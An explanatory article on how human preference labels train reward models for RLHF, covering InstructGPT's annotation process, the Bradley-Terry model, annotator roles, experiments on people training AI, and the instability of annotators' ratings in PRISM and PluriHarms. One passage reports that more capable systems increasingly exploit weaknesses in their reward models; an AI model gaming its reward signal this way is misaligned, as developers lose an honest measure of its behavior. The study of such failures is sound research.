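# Getting reliable value judgments from human annotators for reward models

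## How annotators' choices train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. It is best known for its use in language models, the systems behind chatbots. Human annotators read two outputs and record which is better, producing a preference label. A second program, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these labels to give any output a numerical score. The developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. Annotators see only a small sample of the system's outputs, and the reward model scores the rest in their place.

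Developers train reward models on annotators' choices because many tasks have no answer key. A program could check an answer to the question of who is president of the United States. But when Lambert's short book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, the only basis for judging is which one readers prefer.

### From a prompt to a label

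OpenAI closely documented the annotators' work on InstructGPT, a family of language models from 2022, and later systems were trained in broadly the same way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which could continue text but often ignored instructions. Annotators first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model then produced most of the responses that annotators compared.

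One prompt in the paper is a question about what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Suppose the model gives two responses. Response A is one sentence saying that the pumpkin will burst. Response B is a paragraph explaining that nobody can accurately predict the outcome, since it depends on the size, weight and density of the ball, among other things. An annotator reads both and picks A. The label records that A beat B on this prompt, but not the annotator's reasons.

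About 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, did this work. To screen candidates, OpenAI's researchers labeled a set of examples themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them in flagging sensitive text and ranking responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7 with a soft cutoff of 6, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. This screening favors people who judge as the researchers do. Ouyang and colleagues accept that their models reflect the researchers' preferences as well as the annotators', since the researchers also wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room.

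OpenAI told annotators to work out what the user wanted and to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. It told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluations of the models.

To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI showed annotators four to nine responses to the same prompt at a time, rather than two, and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 preference labels and nine give 36. About 33,000 training prompts yielded roughly ten times as many pairs. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely to predict new ones well. Keeping all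 the pairs from a prompt in a single training step prevented the overfitting.

### From labels to scores

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer removed and a new one attached that outputs a single number. To learn from labels it needs a rule connecting scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

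Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of response A to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. If the scores are equal, the model predicts that annotators will choose A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the prediction rises to about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to about 88%.

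Comparisons between responses cannot fix the absolute level of their scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. Adding 5 to every score does not change the predicted probability that an annotator prefers one response to another. OpenAI set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that the answers its annotators had written averaged 0.

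Training consists of adjusting the reward model until its predictions fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for one label is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the annotator chose (the winner), y_l is the one the annotator passed over (the loser), and log is the natural logarithm. InstructGPT's version averages this over all the pairs in a ranking and then over all prompts. The loss is small when the reward model already gave the winner a much higher score and large when it favored the loser. Its slope determines how hard one label pushes: the winner's score goes up, and the loser's down, in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), the probability that the reward model had given to the choice the annotator did not make.

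| Winner's score minus loser's score | Predicted chance of the annotator's choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Suppose both pumpkin responses start with a score of 0.4, and the training procedure multiplies each push by a step size of 0.1. When the annotator chooses A, its score rises to 0.45 and B's falls to 0.35, which raises the predicted preference for A from 50% to 52.5%. If a second annotator chooses B, both scores return almost to 0.4. With many annotators, the pushes toward A and B balance when the predicted preference for A matches the share of annotators who choose it. If 73 in 100 choose A, the gap between the two scores settles near 1.

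In a real reward model, the two scores depend on shared weights, which that arithmetic leaves out. Liu and colleagues write the score as a weighted sum of features, which are the thousands of numbers the language model uses internally to represent a prompt and response. When an annotator prefers A to B, training shifts the weights toward the features A has and B lacks. Response A is more direct than B, but it is also shorter, more confident and more likely to be right, and a single label raises the weight on all of these qualities at once. Only labels on other pairs, where these qualities don't all occur together, can show which of them annotators cared about. Because the weights are shared, the reward model can score responses that no annotator has read, but a mistaken label also affects scores on other prompts.

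InstructGPT's reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of annotators whose labels they had trained on, and about 70% of the choices of annotators whose labels OpenAI had held out.

### From scores to behavior

Annotators take no part in the last stage. The AI system receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI ran this stage on about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. If the reward model scores direct answers above evasive ones, the system gradually becomes more direct on every topic.

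The system could also drift toward text that the reward model overrates. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty from the score:

reward = r(x, y) − β log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x))

The two π terms are the probabilities the system gives response y now and gave it before this stage began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a response that has become 20 times as likely loses about 0.3 points. On average, the penalty equals β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the system near the kinds of text for which the labels give the reward model's scores some support.

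The procedure worked well as judged by the annotators, who preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to plain GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons.

### Human labels in 2026

Models are now trained on other signals as well as human labels. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on "verifiable or rubric-graded rewards" as a standard stage of training. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A rubric-graded reward comes from a grader, often another language model, that marks the response against a written list of criteria.

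In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA describes using checkable rewards and RLHF side by side, with each response going to either a verifier or a reward model depending on the task. A solution to a competitive programming problem earns 1 for full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise. For one specialist model trained on science and mathematics, another language model judges whether the answers are correct. For conversation, NVIDIA still relies mainly on RLHF. It uses RLHF to train a specialist "alignment teacher", partly on newly collected preference data, and then trains the final model to imitate this teacher and others. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of imitation and 30% in the second. In describing this teacher, NVIDIA doesn't say whether people or models supplied the new preference data.

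Many reward models are now generative, meaning that they reason about the responses in words before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such models generalized better than Bradley-Terry ones. They still need labels, because NVIDIA trains them by rewarding verdicts that match recorded preferences. Its data for Nano came from three datasets: the human-labeled HelpSteer3, a public set of human votes between chatbots' answers, and a synthetic set on safety. The generative reward model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) can also judge by written principles, so developers can change what it rewards without retraining it. NVIDIA reports in that paper that larger and more capable systems increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, and that generative reward models reduce the problem but leave substantial failures.

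Some preference labels come from how a pair was constructed, with no annotator involved. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA assembled 82,000 pairs, combining human-labeled collections with pairs it constructed itself. In one method, it gave a strong model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt to get a fluent but bad response, then labeled that response worse than a good one from a weaker model.

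The leading closed laboratories disclose much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 confirms that workers hired through data platforms still do "preference selection", but its account of the training process covers everything after the initial training on text in one sentence and gives no number of workers or labels. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning but not preference labels or reward models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a European Union template, lists data made by vendors and by experienced professionals but doesn't mention preferences either. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI refers only to information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of these systems'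 behavior comes from human labels. In NVIDIA's recipes, at least, the labels matter most for conversation and general helpfulness, where there is least to check a response against.

### Random and systematic error

Some labeling errors are random. An annotator who misreads a response or clicks the wrong button is as likely to favor one kind of response as another, so these errors tend to average out with more labels. If 60% of all annotators would choose A, the share in a sample of 10 will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, and the share in a sample of 1,000 by about 1.5. OpenAI had most InstructGPT comparisons labeled only once to save money, although two annotators agreed only about 73% of the time. Errors therefore had to average out across similar prompts, through the reward model's shared weights.

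Random error affects the scores even with unlimited data. If 88% of annotators favor A and one label in ten flips by accident, the recorded share falls to about 80% and the gap in scores shrinks from 2 to 1.4. But A still scores higher, and the next stage of training depends mostly on the order of the responses.

Systematic error pushes many labels in the same direction, and the reward model cannot distinguish it from a real preference. The pumpkin prompt is probably an example. The finished InstructGPT gave an answer much like response B, saying that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, although Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would likely explode completely. They suspected that their instructions were partly to blame. They had told annotators to reward epistemic humility (admitting the limits of one's knowledge), which may have led annotators to favor answers that hedged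 and the reward model to learn that preference. They did not test this by collecting labels again under different instructions.

If the explanation is right, collecting more labels would not have helped. For example, if the instruction adds one point to any hedged answer, a direct answer that should lead by half a point will instead trail by half a point. Annotators will then choose it about 38% of the time, and a million labels would only measure that 38% very precisely. Checking annotators against each other wouldn't expose the problem either, because people who follow the same instruction tend to agree. The last stage of training then makes the problem worse, because the system gets the bonus on every prompt where it can hedge.

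Sometimes, whether a label is wrong depends on what the developer wanted it to measure. Annotators labeling InstructGPT's training data were following OpenAI's instructions if they ranked a helpful but inaccurate answer first. But Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness first in their final evaluations, and they write that these criteria are what they "really care about".

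## What a preference label is supposed to report

Whether a label is accurate depends on what the developer wanted it to report, which developers rarely spell out. Suppose an annotator marks a chatbot's answer as harmful and the developer thinks it harmless. The label is wrong if the annotator's job was to apply the developer's idea of harm, but it may be accurate if the job was to give an ordinary person's view. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment to new cases, giving evidence about something independent of the designers, and exercising authority over how the system behaves.

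### Extension, evidence and authority

The evidence role comes in two versions, because reporting a fact and reporting a community's opinion call for different annotators.

| Role | A label is wrong when | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | the designers would have chosen otherwise | people who judge as the designers do | as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | it misreports the fact | people who know the subject | as a sign that someone is mistaken |
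| Evidence about a community's views | it misstates what the annotator or the community thinks | a representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | as part of the finding |
| Authority | it falls outside any reasonable view of the question | a random, representative sample of the public | as a dispute to settle by a fair rule |

In the extension role, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. Designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with, because it is only a guess at their own view. Coyne treats InstructGPT as a clear example, since its researchers screened for annotators who agreed with them and acknowledged that they were aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences. Other parts of the procedure fit this role less well. Asking candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify makes sense if the researchers wanted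 knowledge they lacked. The instruction to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" also left annotators to guess whose idea of harmless to use. Coyne suspects that vague instructions like this partly explain why agreement among annotators is often so low, but does not test this.

Annotators who give evidence can show that the designers are wrong. When the evidence concerns a fact, Coyne considers a majority vote defensible because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each annotator has a 60% chance of being right and they err independently, the majority of 11 annotators is right about 75% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because the false answer sounds more convincing, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding annotators lowers that rate further.

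Labels meant to measure a community's opinion are more like poll responses. Two annotators can disagree about whether a joke is offensive and both report their own views accurately, so high agreement isn't a sign of quality and may mean the sample is too narrow. If 60% of a community finds the joke offensive, that percentage is the result to report, and taking a majority vote would discard it.

Coyne's examples of the evidence role are less clear-cut than InstructGPT. In its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret both words "as they see fit" and did not filter the workers for agreement. In a project from the same year, DeepMind asked annotators whether responses broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Coyne thinks the DeepMind annotators were being asked about an objective matter. But DeepMind chose the rules, so the annotators could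 equally have been extending the designers' judgment.

If labels are treated as having authority, they count because of who gives them. The developer has to act on them even if it is not persuaded that they are correct, much as a government abides by the decisions of an independent agency it set up. Coyne calls such a pool of annotators a "mini-legislature". A single freelancer does not have this authority, but a group might if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to defer to it. The errors are then mostly procedural, such as a skewed sample or a company overruling results it dislikes. A company might also advertise public input while keeping most of the power. Coyne compares this to laundering responsibility, because blame for harmful outputs appears to pass to the annotators.

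Extension and authority clash, because annotators picked for agreeing with the designers cannot exercise independent authority over them. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are drawn at random from the public. Extension and evidence usually conflict, unless the designers themselves want annotators to track an outside standard, such as medical fact. In that case they should hire doctors rather than people who think like them.

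### A medical question, a joke and a parent's care

Coyne chooses a role by looking at what would make an answer to the annotator's question right. For example, a user might ask what dose of a medicine is safe for a child. The safe dose doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so the developer needs evidence from people with medical knowledge. A label that favors the wrong dose is wrong however many annotators agree with it, and if two pharmacists disagree, the developer should check the answer rather than average their judgments.

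When a user asks for a joke to tell at a colleague's retirement party, very little about the quality of the response is independent of opinion. Whether the joke is funny depends on how people react, and whether it is offensive depends on community standards, so the developer wants evidence about an audience for both. Whether the assistant should be playful or dry is a matter of style, which Coyne leaves mostly to the company, which has a stake in how its product sounds. An annotator who hates puns and marks one down gives accurate evidence of their own taste, but if the company's guidelines call for puns, the label is wrong as an application of the company's judgment.

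Suppose a woman writes that her father, who has early dementia, keeps falling but refuses to leave his house. She asks whether to move him into a care home. Response A tells her warmly that moving him is the loving thing to do and understates the help he could get at home. Response B describes the available help correctly and gives more weight to his refusal, but its tone is impersonal.

The developer needs evidence about accuracy from people who know elder care. Warmth depends on the company's own style, and perhaps also on evidence about how distressed users react. These sources don't help much in deciding how to weigh the father's refusal against his safety and his daughter's own life. Reasonable people persistently disagree about such questions, and Coyne rules out the evidence role where no outside standard settles them. The remaining options are the designers' view and a representative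 public's view. The developer also has to decide whether the assistant should take a side at all. Coyne recommends authority for a similar choice in politics, whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, even though the election has a factual winner.

A single label marking A as better combines all of these judgments. *Helpful or Safe?* looks for this in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset whose ratings came from GPT-4 rather than from people. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with its labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of 500 randomly chosen pairs. A scorer trained on separate safety data agreed on only 45.2%, slightly below chance. The paper takes this as a sign that the labels trade safety for helpfulness. However, most random pairs probably raise no safety question, and on those a safety scorer would agree with the labels about half the time anyway.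 The result is better evidence that the labels carry little information about safety than that they favor less safe responses.

Coyne proposes splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own annotators, instructions, checks and method of combining labels. NVIDIA does something similar by dividing work between automatic checks and reward models, but it sorts whole prompts, while Coyne wants to divide the judgment of a single response. Coyne cites a 2024 study in which labels on particular aspects of a response worked better than overall labels.

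Collecting separate scores costs more, and the developer then has to combine them. Suppose B leads by 2 points on accuracy and A by 1 point on warmth. With equal weights B wins, but if warmth counts three times as much, A wins. Coyne answers that a single overall label also contains weights, but hides them, and that developers can ask whether designers, evidence or the public should set them. The first answer is right and supports splitting, because people can dispute weights they can see. The second does little to settle the woman's question, which is itself about how to weigh her father's wishes against his safety. The proposal also assumes that annotators can judge accuracy without letting warmth sway them. Splitting looks most useful for cases like the child's dose, where one dimension has a clear standard and the people who know that standard are easy to identify.

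### Tastes, predictions, moral judgments and lessons

Even when a developer has settled on a role, annotators may be doing something else. Four of them could record the same label, a preference for response A, for different reasons. The first finds it more pleasant to read, which is a personal taste. The second predicts that a worried daughter will like it. The third makes a moral judgment that the daughter's own life deserves more weight than response B gave it. The fourth thinks the two responses are about equally good but has seen the model lecture too many users, and picks A to teach it to stop.

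Annotators' own tastes can serve as a poll of users if the annotators resemble the users. A developer could check annotators' predictions against how users actually respond. OpenAI asked for something close to a prediction when it told InstructGPT's annotators to work out what the user wanted. If the developer thinks there is a moral truth, an annotator's moral judgment might serve as evidence of it. Otherwise, the annotator might be exercising authority by making the judgment.

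A label meant to teach the model a lesson is more about the model's future behavior than about the two responses on the screen. It can also exaggerate the annotator's preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if an annotator would naturally pick the direct answer 73% of the time, the gap between the two responses' scores is 1. If the same annotator picks it 95% of the time to make a point, the gap rises to about 2.9.

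Coyne suggests wording the question to fit the annotator's role. "Which best fits company policy?" suits extension, and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" suits gathering evidence about a community. Asking whether the system should be able to produce the output at all invites annotators to exercise authority, and probably to teach. Coyne acknowledges that experiments are still needed to show how much such wording changes what annotators do.

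### When people know they are training an AI

A group at Washington University in St. Louis has studied lessons of this kind with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so a player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. But people often reject offers they consider unfair.

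Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023) reports two experiments in which participants accepted or rejected 24 offers of a share of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. Offers of $1 to $3 counted as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair. Participants received 5% of their winnings from one random round, so turning down $3 put 15 cents at risk. Some learned that their choices would train an AI, and a webcam icon reminded them in every round.

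In the first experiment, the 110 people training an AI rejected unfair offers more often than the 103 in the control group. The test statistic implies a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The groups treated fair offers alike. But the training group expected to play against the AI later for higher stakes, so they may have rejected unfair offers to teach it to make them better ones.

The second experiment therefore added a group of 107 people who knew that only others would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 people who expected to face it themselves. Both groups rejected more than the 101 controls, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Direct self-interest can't explain the new group's higher rejection rate, though Treiman and colleagues note that participants may have hoped others would return the favor.

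Treiman, Ho and Kool's *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports the same shift across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's announcement, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). When people who had trained an AI played again, they kept rejecting unfair offers at the higher rate, even though they knew their choices would no longer train anything. The researchers interpret this as a habit. If they are right, a developer cannot get an annotator's ordinary preferences back just by announcing that the next batch of labels is for another purpose.

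It's less clear that participants meant to teach anything. The researchers did not ask about motives, and Kool suggested that people might not have been thinking about future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out". *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) explored this in three experiments in which participants trained an AI to respond to offers. Some would later make proposals to it themselves. These participants would have earned more by accepting low offers, both immediately and later, when the AI had learned to accept low offers from them. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely on intuition when training AI, but someone deliberately training the AI to reject unfair offers would have made the same choices.

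Knowing about the training may not be enough to change behavior. In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Opting In?* (2026), most participants agreed to train an AI but chose not to read how it would use their data. They behaved like people who had heard nothing about training, while those who read the information rejected unfair offers more often. Participants chose whether to read, so some of the difference may come from who reads such notices. Either way, a developer who pools readers and non-readers is combining two kinds of data as if they were the same.

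None of these participants compared chatbot responses, and professional annotators always know that their work trains a model, so the size of the effect on preference labels is unknown. Whether the shift is an error depends on the annotator's role. The training group's choices are biased if a developer wants to predict which offers people accept in ordinary life, but a developer who wants to know how people think an AI should bargain may learn more from that group than from the controls.

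### A survey and a form of content moderation

*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF combines two older practices, surveys and content moderation. It is a kind of survey because it collects, filters and combines people's judgments, and it is content moderation because the result determines which outputs a system produces or suppresses. The paper bases this argument on OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017, and focuses mainly on how companies select and instruct annotators.

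They find that RLHF procedures fall short of established survey standards, including construct validity (a question measures what it claims to measure) and a clear definition of the population that respondents represent. InstructGPT's developers, for example, favored labelers who agreed with the research team at least 75% of the time, and told labelers in advance what a good answer was. A polling firm that treated its respondents this way would learn little about the public.

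The same choices make sense, however, if annotation is treated as moderation. A company that moderates content wants its moderators to apply its rules consistently, and screening and detailed instructions help with that. The survey criticism therefore applies fully only to developers who present their models as reflecting the values of users or the public, and less to those who openly use annotators to extend their own judgment.

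D'Alonzo and colleagues find that RLHF embeds its norms deep in the system, where outsiders can hardly examine them. Unlike a written moderation rule, which people can read and contest, a preference that a reward model has learned from thousands of labels is not written down anywhere. They conclude that companies disclose too little for outsiders to assess whose values a deployed system reflects, and call for much stronger transparency standards.

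### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise objections that better surveys would not resolve. They deny that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that AI systems should aim at anyone's preferences, whether a user's, a developer's or humanity's. They propose instead that a system meet normative standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

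The objection applies even to flawless labels. Suppose that the woman asking about her father, and nearly everyone in her position, prefers response A because it relieves her guilt. A label that records this preference is accurate, and the reward model should learn it. Yet a good social worker would not understate the help available at home just because the woman would rather hear that. The standard for a good adviser depends on what advisers are for, and surveying people about which advice they enjoy is a poor way to discover that standard.

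One reply is that a preference label can record something other than a preference, because the meaning of the annotator's choice between two responses depends on the question asked. If the developer asks which response a good adviser would give, the label records a judgment about a standard. Coyne allows for this when designers want annotators to track something beyond the designers' own opinions. Someone still has to interpret the standard by comparing particular responses. For example, a rule that an assistant should respect a relative's wishes doesn't settle how to answer when the relative keeps falling.

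On this view the two approaches can be combined. People with a stake in the system exercise authority by agreeing on the standards, and annotators then apply them. Coyne describes an existing method with a similar structure, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside group writes the principles and a language model applies them to outputs.

The reply is a large concession, though, because it limits "Which do you prefer?" to matters of taste. It also doesn't change how the reward model combines different qualities into a single score. Enough warmth can still make up for a false statement about home care, even if the standard for a good adviser would forbid the false statement altogether.

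## Whether annotators hold stable preferences

A developer who trains a reward model on people's preferences needs annotators whose preferences are stable. If a woman asks whether to move her father into a care home, an annotator might pick the warmer of two responses on Monday and the more informative one on Thursday. The interface would record a clear choice on either day, and the reward model would learn from whichever one the developer happened to collect.

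### Four reasons for giving two answers

In a 1964 study of public opinion, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their earlier answers. Many of them apparently had no opinion to report, and answers given without an opinion are called non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF collects many such answers. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and even sophisticated people do so on questions they have never considered.

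The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. This would explain why people choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate, and why they sometimes choose one option but rate the other higher. Baruch Fischhoff, also a psychologist, asked in the title of a 1991 article on eliciting values, "Is there anything in there?" In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) draw from Fischhoff's work the hopeful answer that people do have values, but in an unfamiliar situation they need to reflect before those values become a definite preference.

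The annotator judging the care-home responses may care about both safety and independence, and her previous task may affect which comes to mind first. She may pick A after reading about a fatal fall and B after reading about a family that overruled a grandparent. But she might also give those two labels because she carelessly misread a response on one of the days, or because she changed her mind, perhaps after her own mother moved into a home that week and was happier there.

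When an annotator gives two conflicting labels to the same pair of responses, the developer can't tell from those labels alone whether she made a slip, changed her mind, or has a constructed preference or a non-attitude. A few more labels might make this clear. After a slip, her later answers return to her usual one, and after a change of mind they stay with the new one. A constructed preference shifts with whatever she has just been thinking about, while a non-attitude shifts for no reason related to the responses. The developer should correct a slip, keep the newer label after a change of mind and discard a non-attitude. A constructed preference can be worth keeping. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference can be defensible, for example when an annotator would choose response A in 75% of contexts.

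### Repeating, rewording and reversing

The standard tests ask the same annotator for a judgment again while changing something that shouldn't matter.

| What changes | What a different answer can mean | Who can pass without a real preference |
|---|---|---|
| Only the time | a non-attitude, a constructed preference, a slip or a change of mind | someone who remembers the earlier answer, or always picks the left-hand response |
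| The wording, but not the meaning | a preference built from surface cues, or wordings that were not equivalent after all | someone who gives everything the same score |
| The order of the two responses | a habit of picking by position, or no preference strong enough to overcome one | someone who always picks the longer response |

The tests work best in combination. For example, an annotator who always picks the left-hand response will choose the same response every time a comparison is repeated exactly, but will switch whenever the order is reversed. Even together, the tests can't show that a label is accurate, because an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass all of them.

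Repeating an item too soon mostly tests the annotator's memory, but after months the annotator may really have changed their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between repeats, and waiting one to two weeks for the most thorough testing.

Real but weak preferences look surprisingly unstable on these tests. Suppose an annotator picks A with probability p each time, independently. The chance of giving the same answer twice is

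p² + (1 − p)²

An annotator who chooses between A and B at random will make the same choice on a repeat 50% of the time. This rises to only 62.5% for someone who picks A 75% of the time, and to 82% for someone who picks A 90% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator as an inexpensive check. But with 20 repeats, an annotator whose true rate of agreement is 70% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. That many repeats is enough to estimate the overall consistency of a large pool of annotators, but not to decide which ones to drop.

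Rewording the guidelines can have a modest effect on agreement between annotators. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing them lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, even though the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a test in which annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated them again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. The annotators agreed with each other much less, especially about similarity of meaning, so individual ratings can be stable even when annotators disagree. However, one point is a quarter of the scale's range, and judging similarity involves a person's values much less than the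 care-home question does.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Most preference datasets can't be used to test whether annotators' preferences are stable, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two public datasets.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people hold conversations with 21 language models. Participants began each conversation with a prompt they wrote, then rated responses from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses to each new message.

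In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. They did not collect ratings of responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items with an embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. They called a pair inconsistent if the same annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points, as they did for 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

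Some annotators gave very different scores to identical or similar items. One PRISM participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user says "Hello" and the model offers help. One PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

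The researchers then classified the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. They judged 25 (57%) to be non-attitudes and 14 (32%) to be constructed preferences. In one of the 14, the annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers attributed four pairs to confusion or inattention, including one in which the model had only repeated the user's message and the annotator gave it scores of 47 and 1. They judged the last pair to reflect a real but unsettled view.

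The 57% covers only the 44 pairs selected because their scores differed, so it leaves out identical exchanges that got similar scores both times. The 25 non-attitudes are less than 4% of the 683 similar pairs. Neither percentage is the rate of non-attitudes among PRISM labels, which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge their method can't estimate.

The classification also rests on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. They judged that nobody could have one about greetings or thanks, so they classified all 18 pairs of that kind as non-attitudes. Noisy labels on such pairs probably do little harm to a reward model. The other seven non-attitudes were factual exchanges. None of the 18 pairs involving opinions, values or creative and other tasks counted as a non-attitude, which fits poorly with the paper's warning that such failures are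 common for the value judgments that matter most to alignment.

Some of these pairs may be two ratings made on the same screen rather than repeats over time. In one, the user thanks the model for its advice and the model replies that it was happy to give tips on investing. A participant probably didn't have that exact exchange in two separate conversations. More likely, the model produced the same reply twice in one turn and the participant rated both copies. A participant who had to choose between identical replies might have pushed one slider up just to make a choice. Several published examples also include a score of exactly 50, although participants couldn't see the numbers, so they may have left those sliders in the middle.

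### A pooled rate of 20% and a median of 56%

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine for the typical annotator. This figure and the pooled rate of 20% can both be true if annotators contribute very different numbers of pairs. Suppose two annotators have two pairs each and are inconsistent on one, while a third has 16 pairs and is inconsistent on two. The pooled rate is 4 in 20, or 20%, while the median annotator's rate is 50%.

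An appendix to the paper suggests a different explanation. It reports 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, rather than 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent. This larger pool has about 31 pairs for each of the roughly 1,400 annotators the researchers could test, and a median of 56% is what one would expect from it. The paper's average gap of 23.7 points also seems to come from the larger pool. For the 683 pairs to have that average, the 136 inconsistent ones would have to differ by almost 59 points on average, but the 44 exact repeats differed by 35.

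Pairs in the larger pool seem to be matched on their prompts alone. PRISM's 8,011 opening prompts, with up to four responses each, could yield about 48,000 pairs of different responses to the same prompt. An annotator who scores two such responses differently expresses a preference. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that PRISM participants rated the responses they chose 81.7 on average and the others 54.1. If this reading is right, the 56% mostly measures how often people like one response more than another.

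The smaller pool has a milder version of the same problem. In 71 of its 136 inconsistent pairs, the two responses were not identical, so the annotator may have been reacting to a real difference.

### Whether the similar prompts were equivalent

Two prompts can have similar embeddings but differ in how harmful they are. Such pairs should be common in PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, ranging from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and kept at most two versions per prompt.

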